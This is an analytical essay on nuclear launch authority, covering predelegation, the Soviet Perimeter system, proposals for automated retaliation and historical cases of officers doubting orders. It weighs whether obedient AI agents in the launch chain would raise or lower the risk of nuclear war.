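A commander's authority depended largely on where the weapons would explode. Commanders could use nuclear weapons against incoming bombers, or submarines about to fire missiles, without consulting the president. Eisenhower considered this much less serious than other nuclear use, because the explosions would be far from cities. If Soviet strategic forces attacked the United States and nobody could reach the president, the head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to attack the Soviet Union. If the Soviets attacked only American forces abroad, the commander there could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but the National Security Archive notes that he could not automatically strike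 Soviet territory.

Eisenhower attached conditions to this delegated authority. Except in air defense, commanders had to do all they could to reach the president, short of losing their forces. The instructions to Strategic Air Command, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, cover a nuclear attack that has "in fact occurred" and that commanders have authenticated by procedures the president approved. The Atlantic commander also had to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how Eisenhower kept tightening the wording so that nobody would assume the authority by accident. Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them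 to no one else.

Even so, predelegation cannot work if a lock keeps the commander from acting alone. To retaliate after Washington is destroyed, the commander must already have everything needed to issue a genuine order. Feaver and Geers point out that the commander can then make an unauthorized order look genuine to everyone below. In January 1961 the White House aide McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate who faced a large Russian military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own. Two years later Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake a nuclear accident for an all-out attack.

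The commanders were not always reassuring. In 1957 Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. His successor, Thomas Power, whose subordinate feared he was unstable, told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. Obedient AI agents would have ignored Power's rank, but they would have launched if he had declared Washington destroyed and sent the right codes, because the president had authorized him in advance to give that order.

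The United States reportedly planned to withdraw at least some of these permissions in 1976, though Blair's research indicates that predelegation continued at least through the late 1980s. Whether any such permissions remain is secret.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union prepared for the same danger with a machine. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was a system for ordering retaliation after the leadership had died. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, reconstruct how it worked from the accounts of former Soviet officers:

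1. The leadership switches the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors watch for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks its links to the General Staff, the military high command.
4. If no order to halt arrives within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority passes to duty officers in a deep bunker.
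5. The officers launch command rockets, which fly across the country and radio launch codes to the surviving missiles.

The former officers disagree about the last two steps. General Varfolomei Korobushin, once deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in a 1992 interview that the sensors would trigger the command rockets without anyone pushing a button. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) prints his interview along with one with General Andrian Danilevich, who said that the Soviets had explored automatic triggering but halted the work because they considered it too dangerous and unreliable. Other accounts also put people in the bunker. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), for example, mentions three officers. Nobody outside Russia can settle the matter, but a system that needed people to launch the command rockets seems more likely.

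Danilevich's worry about reliability was reasonable. When asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, Korobushin told the interviewer only that it was switched off until a crisis. That answer covers peacetime but not a crisis, when the system would be on.

Two veterans of the Soviet program, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, told *Wired* (Thompson, 2009) that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who sees an ambiguous warning may feel that he must launch at once or lose the chance. If retaliation will follow even after his death, he can wait to find out whether the missiles are real. This would explain why Moscow kept the system secret from Washington, even though a secret system could hardly deter an enemy.

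When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do if he were alone in the bunker, Yarynich couldn't say whether he would push the button. With an obedient agent in his place, Soviet leaders could have been surer of retaliation. But the officer in the bunker would be the only person left to question whether the sensors were right, because the people who switched the system on would be dead or out of contact by the time authority reached him. An American missile crew, by contrast, acts on a decision that a president has just made.

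### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own because new missiles could leave too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch, about as long as a president may now have to decide. Stealthy cruise missiles could go unnoticed until they had destroyed command centers.

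Lowther and McGiffin discussed three other remedies. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could adopt a policy of attacking first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Or it could station missiles close to its adversaries, so that they had just as little time to respond and a reason to negotiate. The fourth option was artificial intelligence. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and the system would detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin conceded that AI fails in many ways and said they mainly wanted the problem of time to be taken seriously.

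Perimeter waited for a nuclear explosion, but the American system would act on its own assessment of an incoming threat and, as Field notes, might launch before anything had exploded. That would expose it to every false alarm in the warning network.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the threat had changed less than the proposal assumed. Over a long distance, a hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile and so gives leaders more time. Submarine-launched cruise missiles had already threatened Washington for decades. O'Brien also doubted that a machine could tell what was happening, because an enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a war and destroy many of them once it began. AI has become much better at interpreting ambiguous information since 2019, which weakens part of this objection, but no system can recover data that destroyed sensors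 never sent.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whom Field interviewed, added that no country had ever fought a war with nuclear missiles, so developers would have to train a warning system entirely on simulated attacks. He also feared that people would trust the system too readily. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a computer's missile warning to be false, but a future officer might accept such a warning.

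For the United States, the strongest objection is that it has little need to hurry, because its missile submarines at sea would survive an attack on Washington and could retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin answer that waiting means accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike. But a fast launch does not stop missiles already on their way. It mainly saves American weapons that the enemy would otherwise destroy on the ground, and the submarines make those weapons less essential.

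The submarines would still need an order. O'Brien suggests sending them out with a letter of last resort, as Britain does. The letter contains the prime minister's instructions, and the captain opens it only if an attack has destroyed the government.

### Deciding and executing

"Automating nuclear weapons" can mean that a machine decides when to retaliate, or that machines carry out a decision a leader has just made. Governments have long accepted a good deal of the second kind of automation. According to Korobushin, the Soviet network could deliver an order from Moscow to every launch site in 13 seconds. Horowitz and colleagues describe a 1968 American message system that a person had to start, but that could then transmit a launch order even if the enemy destroyed the command centers.

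Replacing launch crews with obedient agents would automate more of the execution, but the president would still hear the warning, question the advisers and choose whether to fire. Under the Lowther–McGiffin proposal, the machine would judge whether an attack is really happening, which is the step that matters most in a false alarm. The informal understanding between the United States and China against automating nuclear decisions is aimed at that kind of system, and it might not cover obedient agents that replace launch crews.

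Conditional orders make this distinction less clear. An agent that launches under conditions set by a president who has since died is formally executing an order. But someone or something has to determine whether those conditions have been met, and in a nuclear war that is a large part of the decision to launch.

### Orders that wait for a condition

Suppose a president orders agents aboard submarines to carry out a certain plan if a nuclear attack on the United States has occurred and no lawful president has been in contact for 24 hours, and otherwise to do nothing. An obedient agent could follow this order more exactly than a general could. It would not decide, as LeMay might have, that massed bombers were close enough to an attack. It would give up its authority the moment contact returned, which Feaver and Geers think would be difficult to arrange with human commanders in a fast-moving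 crisis. Testers could also check an agent's understanding of the order beforehand, whereas Eisenhower could only have his commanders briefed and hope that they all understood him the same way.

Such agents could therefore reduce the need to predelegate authority to people, and with it the danger that Bundy described. The danger that worried McNamara would remain, because the president's order refers to an attack and the agent has only sensor readings and a silent radio to judge whether one has happened.

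Let *p* be the chance that, in some crisis, a real attack meets the condition. Let *q* be the chance that, without such an attack, faulty readings and broken links make the condition appear to be met. If the agent never misses a real attack, the probability that a launch responds to a real attack is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). With illustrative values of one in 1,000 for *p* and one in 10,000 for *q*, about one launch in eleven would be a mistake. The agent is perfectly obedient in every case, including the mistaken launches, and only better evidence makes *q* smaller.

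Requiring several signs of attack at once helps if they are unlikely to mislead together. But an accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow would produce light, radiation, ground shock and a pressure wave, and it might well cut the links to the General Staff. All of Perimeter's sensors would be working correctly, even though there had been no attack. Such an accident is probably most likely when forces are moving weapons around in a crisis, which is also when the system would be on.

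Conditional orders also fail in cases that the people who wrote them did not foresee or think through. An American plan called Project Furtherance required, in some circumstances, a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers recommended changes that would allow a response against only one of them and keep the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear. Before such changes, a general might have balked at destroying China because of something the Soviet Union had done, but an agent that followed the wording exactly would have carried out the order.

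An agent that follows the president's intent might do better, but it would have to guess what the president would have wanted in a situation the president never imagined. An obedient agent can report doubts about an ordinary order to the person who gave it, but by the time doubts arise about a conditional order, that person is dead or out of reach.

A mistake would be hard to correct. Missiles can't be recalled after launch, unlike the bombers that Eisenhower's commanders controlled. Even before launch, an agent holding a dead president's order to retaliate might not recognize any survivor's authority to cancel it.

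Waiting longer would make these failures less likely. Perimeter's timer allowed an hour at most, while a submarine that the enemy can't find could wait for days. In that time survivors might restore communications, and an agent listening for ordinary radio broadcasts could learn that the country still existed. An agent would not grow impatient or want revenge. Conditional orders therefore look least dangerous for weapons that can survive a long wait. A country with enough of those weapons also has the least need for a quick automated response.

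### Whether an enemy would believe it

A government might also automate retaliation to make its threats more convincing. A nuclear-armed opponent may doubt a threat made over a limited aim, because both sides know that carrying it out could be suicidal. A machine programmed to launch would do so regardless of that risk. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether people in Britain would find an automated threat more convincing than one that a leader had to carry out.

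Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, with Vladimir Putin still in power. In the opening version, Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In the next version, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In the human-controlled form, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated form, an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected the NATO action. British and American intelligence had confirmed that this system was on. Members of the public saw one form of the nuclear threat, while members of Parliament saw both in random order.

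The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the human-controlled one.

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Strong opposition to defying it was 20 percent, against 10.9 percent |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Significantly higher | No statistically significant difference |
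| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No statistically significant difference | Support for defying it was about 9 points lower |

The second public sample read milder wording, without the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. In the first sample, moving from a vague warning to any explicit nuclear threat raised the share who thought nuclear use likely from 35 to 56 percent, a larger effect than automation had. Automation also made the public more afraid of an accidental launch, by over 13 points in the first sample, but did not significantly affect that fear among members of Parliament.

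The parliamentary result is odd because the members became more willing to back down without becoming more convinced that Russia would fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members may have felt less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the machine, or that an automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters. With only 117 participants, the experiment can't show which explanation is right. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects modest and the results somewhat inconsistent.

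Participants in the survey were also told that the automated system existed and was running, which a real government couldn't know for certain. A state can't easily prove that it has such a system, because showing its software to an enemy would reveal weaknesses, and states would have a reason to bluff if automation made threats more effective. Horowitz and colleagues compare the problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window gains nothing unless the other driver sees it happen. Spies, intercepted messages and a leader's public commitments might partly persuade an opponent that the system is real. The survey answers show how people say they would react once persuaded, which may differ from how a cabinet would act under a real nuclear threat.

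Obedient agents in the execution chain would still leave the decision to launch with the leader. Putin could still back down, so using agents that have no fear of death would not in itself strengthen his threat. It might strengthen the threat a little if the opponent had been counting on Russian officers to refuse the order, but Schwartz and Horowitz did not test that. The agents would probably add even less to a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on Russia itself, since few governments would plan a first strike in the hope that the victim's officers would refuse to retaliate.

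## Subordinates' doubts as a check on nuclear use

Hesitant officers can make a government's nuclear threats less believable, but they can also protect people from a terrible order. People in and around nuclear command have hesitated for different reasons. Some doubted that an attack was under way, some that they needed to fire, and some that an order was real. Others doubted the president. An obedient AI agent would have shared some of these doubts and disregarded others, so not every famous case is an argument against using one.

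### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning center when satellites seemed to show five American missiles on their way, perhaps 20 minutes from impact. Petrov reported a false alarm. He was right, as the sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. The Brookings Institution's *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits him with realizing that a real American attack would almost certainly have been much larger. Five missiles could do little damage to Soviet nuclear forces and would only provoke retaliation.

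His reasoning can be expressed as odds. Suppose an officer at first thinks an attack and a false alarm equally likely. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the count of five shifts the odds to 50 to 1 in favor of a false alarm. That result depends almost entirely on the one-in-100 figure. As the Brookings Institution notes, another officer might have thought the five missiles were meant to kill the Soviet leadership, and five would be a sensible number for that.

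The basic facts are well established, since Petrov's former commander described the incident in the 1990s and Petrov often talked about it afterward. Petrov never claimed to have been certain, and put the chances that the alarm was real at about even. It is less clear how close the world came to war. Petrov couldn't launch anything and only passed an assessment to his superiors. They, the General Staff and the Soviet leader would each have had a chance to doubt a report of an attack. He prevented a step toward a mistaken decision, but nobody knows how many of the later steps would have followed.

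The Brookings Institution suggests that an AI system trained on the doctrine of the day might have called for retaliation. If it had, the fault would have been poor judgment rather than obedience. Soviet leaders wanted to know whether missiles were coming, so an agent serving that aim would have reported its doubts, as Petrov did. Petrov also worked outside the execution chain, so replacing every Soviet launch crew with obedient agents would not have replaced him.

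Leonard Perroots, an American Air Force general, made a similar judgment that November during a NATO nuclear exercise called Able Archer. NATO forces loaded dummy warheads onto aircraft. Soviet observers could not tell that they were dummies, and Soviet forces readied weapons with real warheads. Perroots guessed what was happening and advised his superiors not to load real warheads in response. Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. At most, Perroots kept each side's alert from escalating the other's, and he did it by giving advice that his superiors took.

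### The submarine B-59

The best-known story of a subordinate stopping a launch comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On October 27, 1962, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the western Atlantic and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. They didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had no contact with Moscow, and the air on board was hot and foul. Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on the submarine, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper, said war might already have started, and told his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, happened to be aboard. After talking with Arkhipov and the political officer, Savitsky calmed down and brought the submarine to the surface.

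There is little evidence for the popular story that three officers had to agree to fire and Arkhipov alone voted no. In Orlov's 2002 account, the captain controlled his own anger after consulting two colleagues, and other Soviet submariners have doubted that he came as close to firing as Orlov describes. In 1997, Arkhipov recalled a dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when an American plane dazzled the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired past them. The captain could easily have taken this for an attack. Arkhipov was probably a steadying influence, but it is much harder to show that he prevented a nuclear war single-handedly.

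Accounts of B-59's orders also conflict. The written instructions reportedly required a special order from Moscow to use the nuclear torpedo, but some submariners remembered an admiral telling them before they sailed that they could use it if the Americans holed the hull. The hull had not been holed, so firing the torpedo would have been unauthorized under either version.

An obedient agent in Savitsky's place would therefore have done what Arkhipov wanted, because it had no order to fire and would not have been exhausted, half suffocated or angry. The B-59 incident is fairly good evidence in favor of obedience, though people often cite it as proof that nuclear weapons need human judgment. The agent would have faced a harder problem if Moscow had told it to fire when attacked. It would then have had to decide, with nobody to ask, whether practice charges exploding against the hull were an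 attack.

### The disputed Okinawa account

Obedience helps less when an order has the right codes but no leader gave it. John Bordne, a former American airman, says this happened on the Japanese island of Okinawa a few hours before the B-59 incident. He served on a crew that operated Mace nuclear cruise missiles there. According to his account, which became widely known in 2015, a routine radio transmission ended with a coded launch order that matched the crews' own codes at every stage.

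The senior launch officer, Captain William Bassett, was suspicious because American forces were one step below the alert level at which such an order should come, and three of his crew's four missiles had targets outside the Soviet Union. He asked the command post to send the message again, and the same codes arrived. Meanwhile, a lieutenant at another site wanted to go ahead. Bordne says Bassett sent two armed airmen to shoot the lieutenant if he tried to launch before the matter was clear. Bassett then told the command post to either raise the alert level or cancel the order, and it canceled the order.

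This would be an extraordinary case if it happened, but the evidence is poor. The account depends largely on Bordne's memory more than 50 years later, and Bassett had died before it came out. Other veterans of the missile unit deny it and say the procedures would have made it impossible. No released document confirms it.

If Bordne is right, Bassett prevented unauthorized use, since the codes were correct but President Kennedy had ordered nothing. An obedient agent that treated correct codes as sufficient would have launched. An agent instructed to compare the order with the alert level would have caught the same mismatch Bassett did, so this part of his suspicion would be easy to write into a procedure. His other reason, the choice of targets, was weaker than it looks, because American war plans of the time called for attacking China along with the Soviet Union, and a real order could well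 have included those targets.

### Schlesinger, Milley and the missing refusals

An agent that obeys every valid order cannot act on doubts about the person giving the orders. Two senior American officials have acted on such doubts.

In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told officers to check with him or Henry Kissinger before acting on a launch order from President Nixon. Historians have the story mainly from Schlesinger and people around him, and no written order has surfaced. Schlesinger was claiming a power he did not have, since the defense secretary cannot veto a launch.

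The evidence about General Mark Milley is better, because he defended his conduct before Congress in September 2021. In late 2020 and January 2021 Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not planning an attack. After the riot at the Capitol, Knight-Boyle recounts, he also advised officers in the nuclear command system to call him if President Trump gave a nuclear order. Milley maintained that this was simply the procedure. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons 2025), a study of how presidents have handled sole authority, quotes his explanation that the chairman is not in the chain of command but is, by presidential directive, in the "chain of communication". On that reading, he was making sure that officers followed an existing rule, which the president could have changed, whereas Schlesinger had tried to add a rule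 of his own.

Schlesinger and Milley both feared reckless but authorized nuclear use. As far as anyone knows, they prevented none, because neither Nixon nor Trump ordered a launch. Knight-Boyle adds that if either president had, a warning to Schlesinger or Milley might not have been enough to stop the order.

There is no documented case of a subordinate refusing a national leader's order to launch nuclear weapons, but there have been hardly any such orders. Colangelo (2018), in *The Duty to Disobey Illegal Nuclear Strike Orders*, counts only two, both during the Second World War, and Truman did little more than let those bombings go ahead. Kurtz (2024), an Air Force instructor defending the present system in *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?*, takes comfort from "virtually zero evidence" that a mentally unfit president has ever tried to start an illegal nuclear war. That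 is reasonable evidence about presidents, but it doesn't show how officers would respond to such an order, because they have never had to.

### The legal duty to refuse

In *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler* (2017), Kehler told the Senate that members of the US armed forces must follow legal orders from a proper authority and must question, and ultimately refuse, illegal ones. A nuclear strike has to meet the same tests as any other attack. It must serve a military purpose (necessity) and be aimed at military targets rather than civilians (distinction), and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality). In opening remarks printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), he said the military "does not blindly follow orders". When a senator asked what would happen after a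 commander declined to proceed, Kehler said he didn't know exactly.

Four days later General John Hyten, who then led Strategic Command, told a security conference in Nova Scotia that if the president gave him an illegal order he would say so, the president would ask what would be legal, and together they would find another option. Common Dreams' *Experts Warn It Would Take More Than One General to Thwart "Illegal" Nuclear Strike* (2017) set his remarks beside two descriptions of how a president could get around a commander's refusal. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, said that a president could tell the defense secretary to order the commander to go ahead, and could replace either of them if that failed. Blair pointed out that a president could skip the commander and send the order straight to the Pentagon war room.

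An obedient agent could hold most of the conversation Hyten described. It could say that a strike looked illegal, explain why and offer alternatives, and a president who had spoken in anger might accept one. It could also follow the advice Kehler gave Knight-Boyle, that officers who receive an unexpected nuclear order should say they need more information rather than refuse at once. The agent would differ from Hyten only if the president listened and then repeated the order, because Hyten could still refuse and the agent could not.

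Admiral Scott Swift, commander of the Pacific Fleet, seemed to give the opposite answer that summer. When an audience member asked whether he would carry out a nuclear attack on China if President Trump ordered one, he said he would, citing his oath to obey the president (Colangelo 2017, *Would the Military Really Have to Obey a Trump Command*). He and Hyten may not have disagreed much. Hyten was talking about an order he already knew to be illegal, while Swift had been told nothing about the circumstances, as would be true of a launch crew.

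In his 2018 article, the law professor Colangelo examines which nuclear orders are illegal enough to refuse. He starts from the Nuremberg war crimes trials, which rejected the defense that a soldier was only following orders. If soldiers can go to prison for obeying a criminal order, he argues, they must have a duty to disobey it. Armies could not function if subordinates refused every order they thought debatable, so the duty applies only when an order is "manifestly" illegal, meaning that the person knows or plainly should know that it is illegal. The Pentagon's examples include an order to fire on the shipwrecked.

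Colangelo then argues that nuclear weapons differ from others in ways that matter legally. The blast is far larger, the radiation harms survivors for the rest of their lives, and rescuers can hardly reach the injured. So if conventional weapons could achieve the same or a similar military objective near civilians, an order to use nuclear weapons instead may be manifestly illegal.

He does not claim that every nuclear strike is a crime. Some governments and lawyers think that a small weapon used against warships at sea, or against troops in a nearly empty area, might be lawful. He also allows that a strike might be lawful as a belligerent reprisal, an otherwise illegal act that a state commits to make an enemy stop breaking the law. Other lawyers would narrow these exceptions. CSIS's *Rethinking U.S. Nuclear Doctrine* includes an argument that the United States should give up the right to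 reprisals against foreign civilians. *Manifestly Unlawful* (2023), an article on the war in Ukraine, finds that a Russian nuclear strike on a city, at sea or on a remote part of the battlefield could not be lawful, and advises Russian commanders to refuse all three.

Colangelo's argument contains a tension. He accepts that an order is not manifestly illegal if a soldier has to weigh the particular situation to see what is wrong with it. But an officer can only tell whether conventional weapons would have been enough by weighing the situation. Someone who helped plan the strike might know, but a submarine crew would not, and neither would most lawyers on short notice.

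Proportionality is no easier to judge. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff planner, gave Knight-Boyle the example of a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans. He thinks it would be proportionate if someone could show the lawyers that it would save those Americans. In a war between nuclear powers, a president could make a similar claim about many strikes.

The duty to refuse is most useful against flagrant crimes, such as an unprovoked attack on a city. It helps little when a president believes a false warning, because the order to retaliate may look lawful to everyone who handles it.

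### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training as a missile launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course, and he appealed. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know the answer, while Hering said that he did, because he was a human being. A board of officers recommended discharging him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership.

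He had not refused an order, and his question was reasonable, since the codes a crew checks can show only where a message came from. But the Air Force had no good answer to give him. The procedure gives crews no way to examine the president's state of mind, and if crews tried to, many launches would stall.

The official position today is that senior leaders and lawyers have already considered the doubts a crew might raise. Kehler told the Senate that, as head of Strategic Command, he shared a duty with the defense secretary and other senior leaders to settle legal questions "on behalf of" the crews, who must have complete confidence that this has been done. Lawyers review the prepared strike options long before a crisis. Feaver testified that orders arriving through the chain of command are presumed legal. A crew that receives a valid message therefore has strong reason to think that someone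 better informed has approved it, and may not know what the missiles will hit.

The law excuses them for this. Colangelo thinks it would be unfair to punish a submariner who received only coordinates, though he calls it an abdication of duty to keep crews so ignorant. Knight-Boyle notes that an officer who refuses an order that turns out to have been legal can face up to five years in confinement in peacetime, and death in wartime.

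Hering wrote to Colangelo in 2017 that deterrence would be more credible if crews had the information to settle their doubts in advance, instead of "wrestling with the issue when an order came down". He wanted launch officers to turn their keys with a clear conscience when they should. The Air Force had a different idea of reliability and removed Hering instead of resolving his doubts.

His case suggests that replacing the crews with obedient agents would remove less human judgment than it first appears. Reliability screening and constant drill already select people who will comply, the crews know almost nothing about the order, and four willing officers out of ten are enough to launch a squadron's missiles. The commanders and war-room officers who talk to the president are the ones who know enough to refuse for a good reason. Replacing them with obedient agents would remove most of whatever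 check now exists.

### What service members say they would do

In June 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops about obeying orders. Only 9 percent said they would "obey any order", according to The Conversation's *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025). Another 9 percent didn't know and 2 percent declined to comment. Asked for examples of orders they would have to disobey, troops most often named harming civilians, which 26 percent mentioned unprompted.

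The survey also asked troops whether they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city. Of those who saw this question first, 69 percent said they would, compared with 56 percent of those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. Most troops in each group said they would obey an order of the kind Colangelo considers manifestly illegal, even though most troops accept the duty to disobey unlawful orders in principle.

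Thinking about the law for a few minutes shifted people's answers by 13 points. This is encouraging because it suggests that training could make a real difference, but it also suggests that many people had no settled view. During a launch drill, crews work through a checklist and have little occasion to think about the law.

The lab ran a separate survey that month with the polling firm YouGov and found much less obedience. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* (2025) reports that 44 percent of 750 veterans and active-duty personnel said they would take part in the nuclear bombing of a city, 42 percent said they would refuse, and 14 percent chose "other". Some who chose "other" said their decision would depend on whether an enemy had used nuclear weapons first, or on whether they trusted the president's motives. Others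 said they would ask for more information or resign, and one said they would "become violently ill".

The two surveys differ in ways that could explain the gap. The second offered "other" as an answer, and it included veterans. In a similar earlier survey, Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024), 47 percent of the military respondents were 65 or older. If the 2025 respondents were similar in age, many of those who said they would refuse the order would never have received it. The survey of active-duty troops is a better guide to the present force, though it too covered the forces in general rather than the few thousand people who handle nuclear weapons.

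All of these respondents knew that the target was a city full of civilians, which a missile crew would probably not know. Without that knowledge, fewer of them would have had a reason to refuse. Refusal may also depend on whether others refuse. The Conversation cites research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who found that when some troops disobey an illegal order, others more easily find the courage to do the same. Two officers locked in an underground capsule would be unlikely to see anyone refuse except each other.

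A questionnaire can't reproduce the pressures of a real order. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, calls it a "murkier question" whether troops would actually disobey, in a column excerpted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. Kurtz is more confident, arguing that senior officers would give up their jobs rather than help with an illegal nuclear attack. He names several officials who resigned from the first Trump administration on principle. But an official who resigns can be replaced. Kurtz expects that after a first dismissal the news would spread and the crisis would cool. That might happen if the president had started the process when no attack seemed imminent, but if missiles appeared to be ten minutes away, the news would not have time to spread.

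### When doubt does harm

Officers can also doubt orders that they ought to carry out. If the Okinawa message had been a genuine order to answer a Soviet attack, Bassett would have delayed his country's retaliation and threatened to shoot an officer who was doing his duty. He would now look like a mutineer, even though he had acted on the same information and suspicions. Kehler raised a milder version of this worry with the Senate, warning that conflicting signals could leave the nuclear forces confused or paralyzed at a critical moment. He asked Congress to be careful about any change that might weaken the crews' confidence.

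A nuclear order can be lawful and arguably justified. For example, a president might order a small strike on enemy launchers that were about to fire on a city, after every other option had failed. People disagree about whether such a case would ever arise. If it did, people could die while subordinates doubted the order, and an officer with a strong enough revulsion at nuclear weapons might never be persuaded to carry it out.

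Many senior officers think their discretion extends well beyond refusing illegal orders. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* reports a survey of 221 students at three American war colleges, which prepare officers with about 20 years of service for the highest ranks. Just over 87 percent thought that top commanders could, in some circumstances, disobey a lawful order that was immoral or unwise and still be loyal to a higher good. When given specific examples of immoral orders, about 35 percent supported "slow-rolling", or carrying out the order so slowly that little happens, and about 15 percent were inclined to disobey outright. The survey did not ask about nuclear weapons, and its response rate was below 20 percent, but it suggests that a president could not count on senior officers to obey every lawful order.

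An officer who blocks an unwise nuclear strike might prevent a catastrophe, but unelected officers would then be deciding which of an elected president's lawful orders to carry out. On the same principle, an officer might block an order to withdraw troops or to hand over power after an election. The national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, call it "unreliable" to depend on military disobedience that has no clear legal backing, and they also see constitutional dangers in it.

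Subordinates are not always more cautious than their leaders. In the Cuban missile crisis, almost all of Kennedy's advisers, including the Joint Chiefs, recommended air strikes on the Soviet positions in Cuba. The Brookings Institution points out that those strikes could easily have led Soviet troops or submarine commanders to use the nuclear weapons they had with them. Kennedy instead chose the less dangerous course of a naval blockade and a private deal.

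For decades American officers also frustrated presidents who wanted a way to fight a nuclear war without destroying everything. Kos and Gibbons write that Nixon was "visibly horrified" to learn that the most limited option in the war plan used 1,750 nuclear weapons. In January 1974 he ordered the military to prepare smaller options, but the next version of the plan, in 1976, left them out. Strategic Air Command wanted no constraints on it in a war, and when Pentagon officials asked for details of the plan, they were told, often after months, that they had no need to know.

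Franklin Miller, a civilian official, finally got access to the war plans in 1985 and made sure that President Reagan had options for limited strikes. If war had come before then, a president who wanted to hold back might have found only enormous strikes to choose from, because his officers had quietly disobeyed instructions to plan smaller ones. Obedient planners would have given Nixon those smaller options in 1974.

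Doubt could be just as dangerous near the end of a war. Kehler told the Senate that the president keeps the ability to end nuclear operations. Suppose two governments agree to stop after a few explosions, and the president orders the forces to hold their fire. A commander with missiles left, whose country has lost a city, may suspect that the order is an enemy forgery or that the president has lost his nerve, and might keep firing. An obedient agent that recognized the order as genuine would stop.

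## When obedience lowers the total risk and when it raises it

Obedient agents would prevent launches that nobody ordered, but they would also carry out orders that somebody should have stopped. Whether they would lower the total risk depends on how often each kind of failure would happen and how much harm it would do. A simple formula illustrates the comparison, but nobody has measured the quantities in it, so the values below are invented.

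### Comparing the errors

People in the execution chain may use a weapon without authority, carry out a reckless order, or block a justified one.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U | yearly chance of unauthorized use |
| b | yearly chance of a reckless order |
| g | yearly chance of a justified order |
| s_b | chance that people stop a reckless order |
| s_g | chance that people stop a justified order |
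| D_u, D_b, D_g | harm from unauthorized use, from reckless use, and from blocking a justified order |

The expected harm per year with people is then

U·D_u + b·(1 − s_b)·D_b + g·s_g·D_g

Perfectly obedient agents never act without orders and never block one, so only the reckless orders remain, and the expected harm is b·D_b. Subtracting one expression from the other shows that obedience lowers the total when

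U·D_u + g·s_g·D_g > b·s_b·D_b

Replacing people with obedient agents lowers the total risk if people do more harm by disobeying than they prevent by disobeying, and raises it if they do less. Reckless orders that people would have carried out don't affect the comparison, because the agents would carry them out too. A dangerous leader is therefore an argument against obedient agents only if people would stop him.

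An obedient agent can still object before it obeys, so b should count only the orders that a leader insists on after hearing its objections. This assumes that a president would take a machine's objections as seriously as a four-star general's, which is doubtful.

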